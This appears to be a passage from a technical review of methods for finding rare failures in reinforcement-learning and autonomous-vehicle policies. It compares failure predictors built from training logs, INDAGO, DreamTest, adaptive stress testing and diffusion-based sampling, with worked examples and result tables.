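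The drawback is that seeds have no useful measure of similarity. Seeds 41 and 42 can produce completely different flights, so a failure predictor cannot learn anything from the seed numbers. A search can still build on a promising run by repeating its early seeds and changing the later ones, but it cannot predict which untried seed is dangerous.

Ordinary settings can mislead a predictor too. A car might pass an obstacle on the left when the obstacle is slightly right of centre, and on the right when it is slightly left, but waver and hit it when it is exactly in the middle. Because the three scenarios differ by only a few centimetres, most predictors would infer from the first two that the car will avoid the obstacle in the third.

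Pranger and colleagues accept this risk to test a policy for a skiing game with about 2.2 million states. They group similar states, test a fifth of each group and call the whole group safe if every tested state passes. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but they acknowledge that it can miss unsafe behaviour, especially if the states in a group are not alike.

A better description of the scenario may help. Liao and colleagues suggest giving the surrogate the part of the robot's model that processes images and text, so that it could compare what the robot sees instead of table coordinates. The effect of a bad similarity measure also depends on the aim of testing. In a search, it wastes tests, but any failure the search finds is still real. In a weighted estimate, it adds noise but no bias, as long as the tester doesn't rule out any scenario. A performance map is wrong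 wherever the similarity measure is wrong, because most of the map consists of predictions.

The first premise therefore holds for most simulators, in the sense that the algorithm will run. It is weaker for physical robots, where the tester cannot control some settings. Even where the premise holds, it does not guarantee that the predictor will learn anything.

### Can a program tell when a policy has failed?

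A program can easily detect a collision or a fall, but a yes-or-no answer leaves out near misses. In their survey, Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Planes that pass 520 feet apart at the same height satisfy the rule, as do planes that pass a mile apart, but a tester looking for failures should investigate the first pair.

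The usual remedy is to measure how close the policy came to failing. For the aircraft, the margin at each moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100), and the score for the flight is the smallest margin at any moment. The close pass scores 20. A negative score means the planes broke the rule. A computer can derive such a score from any rule written in a suitable formal language, which makes the approach fairly general. But the formula treats a foot of height like a foot of horizontal distance, and Corso and colleagues warn that the quantity with the larger numbers can dominate the score. Rescaling the quantities requires knowing their normal ranges.

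A low score on the policy's own reward is not a reliable sign of failure. Shi and colleagues note that a quadruped's reward often depends mainly on how accurately the robot follows speed commands, so a low reward need not mean a fall. They guide their search with the robot's tilt, its shaking and the strain on its joints, but these measures would not help in testing cars.

Fault is harder to judge automatically. The car company that Uesato and colleagues imagine cares about accidents in which its car is at fault, but a collision detector counts every collision. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) searched for failures in a simulation where two cars following a hand-written driving rule approached a crossing with two pedestrians. A gap of less than half a metre counted as a failure. In all 25 failures the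 search found, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

In one remedy that required no knowledge of driving, the researchers rewarded the search for finding failures whose paths differed from earlier ones. In four of the 25 failures in the new set, a car's own driving brought it too close to a pedestrian, and in six, one car followed another too closely. The pedestrian still caused the other 15.

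A separate test with one car and one pedestrian added a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which defines a safe distance and a proper response when the distance becomes too short. A crash counted only if the car had responded improperly. This excluded crashes that were not the car's fault, but fault depends on the numbers used in the rules. A car travelling at 11.2 metres per second needs 9.1 metres to stop if it reacts instantly and brakes at 0.7 times gravity. If the tester assumes half that braking, the stopping distance doubles, and different crashes may count as the car's fault. A robot arm or a quadruped would need entirely different rules.

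Some tasks still need a person to judge them. Liao and colleagues graded the arm on a scale with levels such as moving within ten centimetres of a block, touching it and grasping it. They mention inconsistent grading as one possible reason their surrogates never became fully accurate. A vision model could take over some of this work. Gross and colleagues used one to describe the last image of a failed lunar landing, but a program had already detected the failure, and sorting failures is easier than detecting them.

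Automatic judgement is thus realistic for physical events that sensors can measure. To judge blame or how well a robot did a job, the tester has to write rules for the domain or keep a person involved.

### Tests that no policy could pass

A test scenario is valid if some policy could succeed in it. A scenario that starts a car one metre from a wall at full speed is invalid, because the car will crash whichever policy drives it. A search for failures tends to drift towards invalid scenarios, because the policy being tested fails them every time. Kang and colleagues consider it impractical to check validity directly in CARLA, since a scenario's feasibility depends on many unwritten constraints among the 66 numbers that define it.

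In their comparison of testing methods, the researchers instead use a second, stronger policy, trained independently. When the policy under test fails, the stronger policy attempts the same scenario, and the failure counts only if the stronger policy succeeds. On random CARLA scenarios, the policy under test failed 7.2% of the time and the stronger one 2.5%. On two simpler tasks, the second policies never failed in random testing.

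The check is domain-agnostic because it needs no rules about roads or walls. If the second policy succeeds, the scenario is possible. If it fails, the scenario may be impossible, or it may be a valid test that both policies fail. The check discards the scenario either way, so it is biased towards weaknesses that the second policy does not share. If the weaker CARLA policy also failed every random scenario that the stronger one failed, the check would discard 35% of the weaker policy's failures. The share could be higher in an active search, which concentrates on difficult scenarios. The discarded failures may include those an engineer most needs to know about, such as failures at a dangerous junction that every current policy handles badly.

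The check can also blame a policy for bad luck. Suppose a patch of ice gives every policy a 50% chance of crashing. In a quarter of paired runs, the policy under test would crash and the second would not, and the check would record a fault. Repeating both runs several times would reveal the mistake but require more rollouts. The second policy also needs the same sensors and controls, or its success shows only that a better-equipped car could have avoided the crash.

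The more practical difficulty is finding a stronger policy, because the best available policy for a new robot is often the one under test. A reference solution like those Tappler and colleagues use can replace the stronger policy if a search or a human operator can produce one.

Gross and colleagues demonstrate another option, which is to compare the policy's own results on easier and harder scenarios. If a policy can balance a pole that starts at a steep angle but drops one that starts closer to upright, the second test was presumably valid, because the policy has already passed a harder one. They found more than 100 such faults in a pole-balancing policy. This method also needs no separate judgement about what a good policy should achieve, but the tester has to know which scenarios are easier. That is obvious for a pole but much less so for a car at a busy junction, where removing a vehicle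 may open a gap that leads the policy to pull out.

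## Learning where a policy fails from its weaker versions

The third premise is that failures follow patterns, so past results predict new ones. But a very reliable policy may have no past failures to learn from. A tester could run the median humanoid from Uesato and colleagues for days without seeing a failure, and a predictor trained only on passes would rate every scenario as safe.

One way around this is to have an engineer list the scenarios that look dangerous. Another is to replace the pass-or-fail result with a graded score, such as the distance between two aircraft, that shows when the policy came close to failing. Both require knowledge of the application, so Uesato and colleagues set out to avoid them. They learned where the policy fails from weaker versions of it, which fail far more often. Training already produces these versions and a record of where they failed, so collecting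 this data requires no extra rollouts.

### From training record to test plan

The record of each training rollout contains the scenario x, the outcome C and a description θ of the policy version that was running. Uesato and colleagues discard the earliest data because a policy that has barely begun to learn fails almost everywhere, so its failures are little help in identifying which scenarios are hard. They then train a neural network f(x, θ) to predict the chance of failure, and set θ to the final version to get predictions for the policy under test.

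To search for a failure, they run the scenario with the highest prediction in a large random batch, as described earlier. To estimate the failure probability, they need scenarios drawn from a particular distribution, and they get them by rejection sampling:

1. Draw a scenario x from P_X.
2. Calculate f(x)^α, which lies between 0 and 1. Setting α to ½ gives the square-root rule.
3. Run the policy on x with that probability. Otherwise discard x and return to step 1.
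4. After each run, divide the outcome C by f(x)^α.

The estimate is the average of the results from step 4, multiplied by a constant Z:

estimate = Z × (1/n) × Σ C_i / f(x_i)^α,

where Z is the average of f(x)^α over scenarios drawn from P_X. The tester can calculate Z as precisely as needed without running the policy at all.

When α is ½, a scenario with a predicted failure chance of 4% has a 20% chance of being run, and one with a predicted failure chance of 0.01% has a 1% chance. A failure in the second counts 20 times as much as a failure in the first. The tester discards most of the scenarios drawn, but each discarded scenario takes the predictor only a moment.

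### Results for the racing car and the humanoid

The humanoid was simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research. The table gives the costs for the median policy in the search and for an estimate of risk that is accurate to within a factor of three.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts per failure | about 1,000 | about 110,000 |
| Reduction in search cost with the predictor | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
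| Rollouts to estimate risk, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Rollouts to estimate risk, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search takes roughly five tracks to find a crash and 35 starting poses to find a fall. For risk estimation on the car, the reduction is 15-fold.

A simpler way to use the same record is to rerun the scenarios that caused failures in training. Uesato and colleagues included this as a baseline, with random testing as the fallback. In the driving task, it fell back to random testing immediately, and in one humanoid case it never found a failure. The final policy may have learned to handle the particular poses that once made the humanoid fall but still be weak in similar ones. A predictor can identify these similar poses even though they are not on the list of old failures.

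These savings depend on having the training record. A tester who receives only a finished policy from another company would have to train weaker versions first, and training the humanoid took nearly 300,000 episodes.

### When weak and strong versions fail alike

The method works only if weak and strong versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the failure chance splits into two factors:

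f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ).

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the scenario and h(θ) is how prone that version of the policy is to failure. Under this model, if a hairpin is ten times as dangerous as a gentle bend for an early version of the policy, it is also ten times as dangerous for the final version, even if both risks are a thousand times smaller.

In this case, the tester doesn't need to know h, which would be the hard part to learn for a policy that almost never fails. The search tries the scenario with the highest g first, whatever the value of h. In risk estimation, if every prediction is too high by a factor of k, then every f(x)^α and the constant Z are too high by a factor of k^α, and the two errors cancel. The tester also accepts more scenarios in step 3, but in the same proportions.

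Nothing forces a real policy to behave this way. Suppose 90% of tracks are easy, 9% have a hairpin and 1% have a bend at the end of a long straight. Early versions of the policy drive slowly. They crash on one hairpin track in five and on one in 10,000 of the others. The final version crashes on only one hairpin track in 100,000 and never on easy tracks. But it has also learned to drive fast, and on one long-straight track in 1,000, it reaches the bend at a speed from which it cannot brake in time. Its failure probability is

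0.09 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

and 92% of that comes from the long straights.

A predictor trained on the early versions ranks the hairpins first. Nearly every batch of 1,000 tracks contains hairpins, so the search tests only hairpins and needs 100,000 rollouts on average to find a crash. Random testing needs 92,000, and a search that tested the long straights would need 1,000.

The risk estimate also becomes less accurate. Under the square-root rule, the long straights get only about a fifth as many tests as in random testing, and the estimate's variance is 4.5 times as high. If the early versions had never crashed on a long straight and the predictor gave a crash there zero probability, the estimate would settle at about a twelfth of the true rate.

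Uesato and colleagues give three replies to this kind of worry. One is that a predictor trained on weaker versions should overestimate the risk, which wastes some tests, rather than underestimate it, which hides failures. That holds for a policy that becomes safer everywhere as it trains, but in the example the predictor underestimates the risk on long straights tenfold. Earlier versions are also not always weaker. The humanoid's reliability rose and fell during training, and the researchers picked the best snapshot to test.

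They also chose a differentiable neural dictionary, a type of predictor that is cautious far from its data. It stores past examples and predicts a weighted average of the outcomes of the most similar ones. This should help with kinds of scenario that training barely covered, but it would not help with the long straights. About 1,000 of the 100,000 training tracks would have had one, and the early versions finished nearly all of those tracks. The predictor therefore has plenty of data on long straights, but that data comes from early versions that drove more slowly.

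The last reply is to run random testing in parallel, as described earlier, which takes at most twice as many rollouts as random testing alone. In the example, splitting rollouts evenly between the two methods finds a crash after about 96,000 rollouts on average. This protects the tester from a predictor that makes the search drastically slower, but the tester still has only a random tester's chance of finding a rare failure. With a budget of 10,000 rollouts, the even split would find no crashes 90% of the time.

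### INDAGO searches from old failures

The original method uses its predictor only to rank randomly drawn scenarios. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) use a similar predictor to build new ones. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a small neural network on the scenarios and pass-or-fail results in the training log. It then uses hill climbing, which starts from an old failure, repeatedly changes the setting that most affects the prediction, and keeps a change if the predicted chance of failure rises. INDAGO can also use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of scenarios, combines pairs of them, and retains those with the highest predicted chance of failure.

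In a parking task, for example, an early version of the policy might hit the car beside the target space. The final version can park there, but perhaps not if its own car also starts facing the opposite way. Hill climbing can get from the old failure to the new one by changing only the starting heading, which is a single number.

Biagiola and Tonella compared these searches with their own version of Uesato and colleagues' method on three tasks, which were parking, a walking humanoid and a small car that steers by camera. Each method proposed 100 scenarios. The humanoid and driving simulators involve chance, so a scenario there counted as a failure only if the policy failed in more than five of ten runs.

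| Average number of failures | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction among random scenarios | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Rerunning old failures unchanged | 31 | 1 | 13 |

The original method beat random testing by a statistically significant margin on all three tasks (the humanoid averages are equal only after rounding), but it did much worse here than in its own paper. One reason is that these policies fail in about 1 in 100 random scenarios, so no method could have beaten random testing by more than a factor of about 100. Another is that the predictors had only about 200 failures per task to learn from. On held-out training data, about a quarter of the failures they predicted for parking and driving were real, compared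 with 62% for the humanoid.

Of the search methods, the genetic algorithm found the most failures, but Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing because the failures it found were more varied. They also checked that the failing scenarios were valid tests by training the policies further on them. The policies learned to handle the scenarios, so they had been possible to handle.

Rerunning old failure scenarios worked surprisingly well at parking, unlike in the earlier results. To see what happens when such scenarios no longer cause failures, the researchers trained new policies in easier environments. Rerunning then found only 1, 1 and 2 failures on the three tasks. INDAGO's classifier, starting from random scenarios, found about 3 on each, and a version that predicted a graded score found 3, 12 and 10.

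That score was the time taken to park, the humanoid's height, or the car's distance from the centre of the road. Someone had to choose each one, and the choice affected the results. Parking time worked no better than pass-or-fail labels, perhaps because a long manoeuvre may only mean that the car started far from its space. So when training failures are scarce, the most successful version of INDAGO uses the kind of hand-made score that Uesato and colleagues wanted to avoid.

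A later version, described in *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025), searches for scenarios that have a high predicted chance of failure and also differ from those already selected. The paper groups failures by how the policy moved and counts each group as one kind of failure. In parking, the tool found a median of 7 kinds, against 5 for INDAGO's genetic algorithm, but fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5). In driving, it found a median of 5.5 kinds against 3. On the humanoid, both tools typically found one kind.

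### DreamTest imagines the rollout

All of these predictors predict the result directly from the scenario. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the rest of the training log, which records what the policy observed at each step, what it did and what happened next. It uses this data to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will change after each action.

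Given a new scenario, DreamTest predicts the policy's first action, then the situation that follows, then the next action, until the imagined rollout has almost certainly ended. At each step t, it also predicts d_t, the chance that the rollout ends there, and y_t, the chance that such an ending is a failure. The score for one imagined rollout is

score = Σ S_(t−1) × d_t × y_t,

where S_(t−1) is the chance that the rollout has lasted until step t. Suppose the chances of ending at three successive steps are 10%, 50% and 100%, and the chances that the ending is a failure are 20%, 80% and 10%. The rollout ends at the three steps with probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.425. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined rollouts, since the model's predictions include chance.

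Xu and colleagues tested it on the same three kinds of task. Their training logs contained 132 failures in 5,099 parking episodes, 836 in 12,000 humanoid episodes and 663 in 5,779 episodes of DonkeyCar, the driving simulator. They first measured how well each predictor ranks failures ahead of passes, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores the failure rate. They then counted new failures among 50 scenarios that each method proposed, using an average of ten separately trained models.

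| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the final policy | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Ranking score, DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Ranking score, best earlier predictor | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| New failures in 50 tests, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| New failures in 50 tests, best earlier predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The ranking scores were 97%, 12% and 39% higher than the best earlier ones, and DreamTest found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures. The humanoid gains over the best earlier predictor could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one new failure in parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four with the humanoid.

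Imagining the rollout helped most where the outcome depends on a long series of actions. When Xu and colleagues kept the world model but skipped the rollout, predicting failure directly from the model's description of the scenario, the ranking score fell by more than half in DonkeyCar but hardly changed for the humanoid. A humanoid's starting pose and joint speeds may largely determine whether it falls, whereas a car can fail at any bend.

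DreamTest still depends on weak and strong versions failing alike. Its imagined rollouts imitate the actions in the training log, many of which came from earlier versions, instead of using the final policy's actions. In the racing example, the imagined car could take the long straight as slowly as an early version would and stop in time. Xu and colleagues suggest using the real policy's actions in future work, which would remove part of this problem, but the world model would still have to predict what happens at speeds that are rare in its data.

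The comparison is also based on the number of simulator runs, so it leaves out the time spent training the models. Ten parking models take more than three hours to train one after another. If a rollout took ten seconds, random testing could run 1,200 scenarios in that time and find about 17 failures, more than DreamTest found in its 50 tests. However, the models can be reused, and random testing would find fewer failures in the same time if each rollout took longer. The tested policies fail 1% to 13% of the time, so the results provide no evidence about how DreamTest performs when failures are as rare as one in 100,000.

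### Stale labels and replayed failures

Xu and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for measuring predictors' accuracy against results in the training log, because the final policy may behave differently in the same scenario. They also criticise earlier failure counts for including old failures, which a search can return unchanged when it starts from them. In DonkeyCar, a genetic search guided by DreamTest itself found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, of which 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log. Some of INDAGO's 42 driving failures may also be copies, but all 42 were real failures, because Biagiola and Tonella ran the final policy on every scenario.

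To avoid both problems, Xu and colleagues reran logged scenarios with the final policy and counted only failures whose settings differed from every failure in the log. (A difference in the fourth decimal place was enough, so they also compared how varied the failures were. DreamTest usually covered more kinds of failure than the other predictors.)

The reruns also provide the most direct evidence on whether old failures predict new ones. The last three rows of this table are calculated from the counts and failure rates in the paper.

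| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failures in the log that became passes | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passes in the log that became failures | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Final policy's failure rate on old failures | about 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Final policy's failure rate on old passes | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of its failures that were old passes | about 30% | 57% | 44% |

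For the humanoid and DonkeyCar, scenarios that an earlier version of the policy failed are about ten times as likely to make the final policy fail as scenarios that an earlier version passed. In parking, the ratio is much higher. The log is therefore a useful guide to the final policy's failures, but between about 30% and 57% of those failures occur in scenarios that an earlier version passed.

Not all of these are new weaknesses. Each scenario had one run in the log and one with the final policy, so a scenario that makes every version fail half the time would change its label half the time by chance. Chance in the simulator is a less likely explanation for parking, where Biagiola and Tonella saw no need for repeated runs. Even there, the random actions policies take to explore during training may have changed some results. Running the old and final versions several times in each scenario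 would distinguish chance failures from new weaknesses.

### Judging difficulty without a training log

A tester without a log can use human judgement instead. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) ask the tester to name the most difficult value of each setting, such as a high starting speed for a lunar lander. Their program spreads tests evenly over the scenario space but tries the difficult values first. It needed less than half as many tests as random testing to find a failure. That gain is small compared with a 198-fold one, but the method needs no training data, and the tester can usually identify the difficult values from the task description.

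Lin and colleagues plotted the failures of their policies and found two main patterns. Some failures formed solid blocks, often at the difficult end of a setting, where one failure helps predict others nearby. Others were isolated points surrounded by passes, like the obstacle exactly in the middle of the car's path. A predictor tends to rate such points as safe, so Lin and colleagues rely on even coverage to find them.

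## Disturbing the policy during a run

The methods so far set up a scenario and then run the policy without interfering. Some failures occur only when a disturbance arrives partway through, such as a gust just before landing or a sensor error just as another car changes lanes. To find these failures, the tester has to choose a sequence of disturbances. With ten possible disturbances at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences, and nearly all may be harmless.

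Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to train a second learner, which controls the disturbances while the policy under test drives the car and tries to cause failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for the failure that is most likely to happen in use, because a tester with enough freedom can nearly always force a failure. For example, it can make an oncoming car swerve across the centre line too late for any driver to avoid it.

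### The reward for a likely failure

At each step t, the learner observes the state of the simulation, s_t, and chooses a disturbance, x_t. The policy under test responds as it would in use, and the simulator moves on one step. The learner's reward has three parts:

- log p(x_t | s_t) at each step before the end, where p is the probability density of that disturbance in that state;
- a bonus, often set to zero, if the run ends in a failure;
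- −d if the run ends without one, where the miss distance d measures how close the policy came to failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely sequence of disturbances has the highest total reward.

Suppose a car cuts in ahead of a truck, and at each of five steps the learner adds an error to the truck's measurement of the car's position. The errors follow a bell curve, so the learner loses k²/2 points for an error of k standard deviations, which is the error's negative log-probability without the constant term. If the run has no collision, the learner also loses 100 points, plus 10 for every metre between the vehicles at their closest.

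| Errors, in standard deviations | Result | Cost of errors | Cost of missing | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Truck brakes, 5 metres to spare | 0 | 150 | −150 |
| 1 at every step | Truck brakes late, 1 metre to spare | 2.5 | 110 | −112.5 |
| 5 at one step | Collision | 12.5 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 2 at three steps | Collision | 6 | 0 | −6 |

The second run's higher reward steers the learner towards errors that delay braking, even though the run is not a failure. The last sequence is about 665 (e^6.5) times as likely as the one above it, so the learner shifts towards it. The penalty for missing has to be large. If it were only one point per metre, the second run would score −3.5, better than either collision, and the learner would converge on near misses.

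Lee and colleagues train the learner with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences and spends more runs on the promising branches. At each branching point, it usually picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward that followed this disturbance, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the search has tried this disturbance, and c is a constant. The second term favours disturbances with few trials. The search works even when the simulator hides its state, because random seeds can stand in for the disturbances.

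### From aircraft to cars and trucks

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They used AST to search 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found near mid-air collisions in 18. Random testing with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, they found 25 in 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from the others, followed the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this weakness, which is some evidence that the search finds real problems.

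*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied AST to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. It also replaced tree search with a neural network that observes the simulation's state. The network found collisions that were more likely to occur, and took fewer simulator steps to find them. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) replaced the step-by-step reward with one for the whole run. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) compared AST with a newer method on several systems, including a simulated lunar lander. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied AST to the driving software of a commercial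 truck.

| System | Disturbances | Source of the likelihoods | Miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Pilots' manoeuvres | Statistical model built from radar records | Closest approach of the aircraft |
| Car at a crossing | Pedestrians' accelerations, sensor errors | Hand-set spread around walking straight on | Car to nearest pedestrian at the end |
| Lunar lander | Errors in measured position and tilt | Hand-set bell curve | Touchdown point to edge of landing pad |
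| Commercial truck | Errors in the nearest vehicle's position | Assumed upper limit on sensor error | Smallest gap during the run |

The basic loop of disturbance, response and reward stayed the same each time, but everything in the table had to be rewritten, along with the definition of failure. AST is therefore domain-agnostic only in the narrow sense defined earlier. An AST learner also needs a likelihood for every disturbance it might choose, whereas the failure predictors of Uesato and colleagues need only a supply of realistic scenarios.

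Small changes to the likelihoods can alter which failure scores highest in the search. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues replaced the log-probability with −log(1 + M), where M is how far a disturbance lies from the average one, measured in standard deviations. Under a bell curve, one error of five standard deviations is about 22,000 times less likely than five errors of one standard deviation each. Their reward subtracts 1.8 points for the single large error and 3.5 for the five small ones, so the learner would choose the much less likely sequence.

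The usual reward also treats disturbances as independent from one step to the next. But a camera on a bent bracket makes the same error at every step. If that error is one standard deviation, 20 steps of it are 22,000 times less likely under this assumption than 20 steps with no error, even though a single bent bracket can cause all 20 errors.

Warner and colleagues assume the largest sensor errors that a safety requirement would allow, so they don't need to measure real sensors. For a car 50 metres ahead, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the truck in the tests. But the assumption only covers the size of the errors, and a small error that persists could do more harm than large ones that cancel out.

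### Why the most likely failure is not a risk estimate

One near-collision that Lee and colleagues found had a probability density of 5.3 × 10^−18. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn against mistaking such a density for the chance of a collision. A density describes one exact sequence of disturbances, and countless slight variations of that sequence might cause the same crash. The density also depends on the units. For a run with 50 disturbances, measuring them in centimetres instead of metres makes it 10^100 times smaller.

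The most likely failure may also account for very little of the risk. Suppose one crash requires a gust with a chance of one in a million, and another kind of crash can happen in 10,000 different ways, each with a chance of one in ten million. AST would converge on the gust, even though the other kind of crash has a total chance of one in 1,000 and so would happen 1,000 times as often.

Lipkis and Agogino, who work at NASA, use the trained learner as a guide for importance sampling. At each step of a new run, they draw an ordinary disturbance and, with probability 1 − ε, add the learner's preferred disturbance, a_t, to it. If the run ends in a failure, it counts with the weight

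w = Π p(x_t) / [ε p(x_t) + (1 − ε) p(x_t − a_t)],

where the product covers every step. The estimate is the average weighted outcome, as before.

They tried this on an aircraft that drifts sideways in gusty wind and does not correct its course. This case is simple enough that the true chance of missing the runway can be calculated, and it is 4.0 × 10^−13. Random testing would need about 2.5 trillion landings on average to produce one miss. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million weighted runs, their estimate was 3.3 × 10^−13, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10^−13.

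The method becomes less reliable on longer runs. With ε set to 0.05, the weight from one step cannot exceed 20, but over ten steps the product can reach 20^10, or about ten trillion. The paper also reports that a partly trained learner consistently leads to estimates that are too low, which makes the system look safer than it is.

In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) replace the weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of drawing samples by making repeated small changes. They start from a failure that AST has found, change its disturbances at random and run it again. If the new run passes, they keep the old one. If it fails, they accept it with probability

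min(1, p(new)/p(old)).

Over many repetitions, the method produces failures in proportion to how often they would occur in use. To estimate the failure probability, it moves gradually from ordinary runs to failing ones and adds up the changes in log-probability along the way. For a drone that drifts up and down and has a true failure probability of 9.9 × 10^−12, about 10 million runs gave an estimate of 8.6 × 10^−12. The standard error was a factor of 1.8 in either direction. Because the calculation uses logarithms, the error range cannot include zero or negative probabilities.

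A second example shows why finding the failure first is useful. A drone has to hover inside a square, but a sign error in its controller makes it ignore any drift close to the diagonals. A learner with no access to the code found these escape routes in about 10,000 runs. Random testing found no failures in about 10 million runs, as many as the whole analysis used. Both examples are far simpler than traffic, and neither involves a trained policy.

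### Sampling many kinds of failure

Delecki and colleagues take another route to variety. Their method, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. Here the samples are sequences of disturbances:

1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model, run them and score how close each came to failure.
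2. Set a threshold that the worst 30% to 50% of the runs fall below.
3. Train the diffusion model to produce sequences with a requested score.
4. Request scores between the threshold and failure, run the new sequences, and repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

The test problems for DiFS ranged from two disturbance values per run to 1,200, the latter for a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground. For the lunar lander, a conventional estimate of the failure probability took two billion random runs and 520 days of computing, and gave about one in 1.8 million. DiFS was limited to 100,000 runs. It reproduced the range of real failures better than AST or the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the worst runs and draws new ones from it.

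A testing method can have a high failure rate and still produce an unrepresentative set of failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21% of the sensor errors generated by a diffusion model caused collisions, and the model had a higher failure rate than the cross-entropy method in all but one traffic scenario. In the remaining scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too many failures of a rare kind and too few of two common kinds. Even a representative sample shows only how common each kind of failure is relative to the others, so the tester must calculate separately how often the system fails.

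### A commercial truck in simulation

Most earlier driving tests of AST and DiFS used simple, publicly available driving models. Warner and colleagues, some of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, tested commercial software in a simulation where a car cuts in ahead of the truck. Under the assumed sensor errors, one of the simple models crashed in 40% of random runs. The commercial software did not crash in any of 2,000 runs, so the 95% upper limit on its failure probability under those errors is 0.15%.

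They trained AST and DiFS for 1,000 runs each, which took about nine and 13 hours, and then evaluated them.

| | Random testing | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs ending in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Time for evaluation | 26 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Computing cost per collision | none found | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Average log-probability of the errors | not comparable | −2,870 | −1,491 |

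Neither collision rate estimates how often the truck would crash on the road. AST found collisions with about a twentieth of the computation DiFS used, but the errors that led to them were much less likely. The gap in log-probability may partly reflect when the collisions happened, since the log-probability of a longer run sums more terms. AST's collisions also tended to resemble one another more than those from DiFS did.

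Warner and colleagues then reused the trained AST learner, without retraining, on cut-ins that happened five metres nearer or farther away. The learner caused 100 collisions in 100 runs at each distance. It transferred successfully, but only across a very small change, with the same truck, simulator and manoeuvre. This does not show that the learner would work at a junction or against another company's software.

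Principal component analysis, which describes many sequences as mixtures of a few basic patterns, showed that 300 AST failures fell into three groups. A typical error sequence from each group caused collisions again in every scenario tested, so an engineer could study three examples instead of 300.

Those examples can still mislead. To cause a collision, the learner had to make the car appear farther left than it was, but it had also learned to make the car appear farther right beforehand, which did not help. An engineer might waste time looking for why the rightward error matters. Removing one part of the disturbance at a time and rerunning the simulation would show which errors are necessary for the collision.

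The truck's software plans its path with rules and numerical optimisation instead of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. AST could test either because it treats the system under test as a black box, but its success on the truck is only indirect evidence that it would work on trained policies.

### Reinforcement learning against a simpler search

A learner that chooses every disturbance separately may not be worth the extra effort. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared such a learner with the cross-entropy method. Each controlled a car that tried to make the vehicles behind it crash without crashing itself. The cross-entropy method worked from a template for the car's behaviour, while the learner freely chose the car's steering and acceleration.

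| | Single-lane convoy | Multi-lane road |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 runs, reinforcement learning | 104 | 155 |
| Failures in 1,000 runs, cross-entropy | 528 | 118 |
| Seconds per run, reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Seconds per run, cross-entropy | 3.6 | 2.2 |

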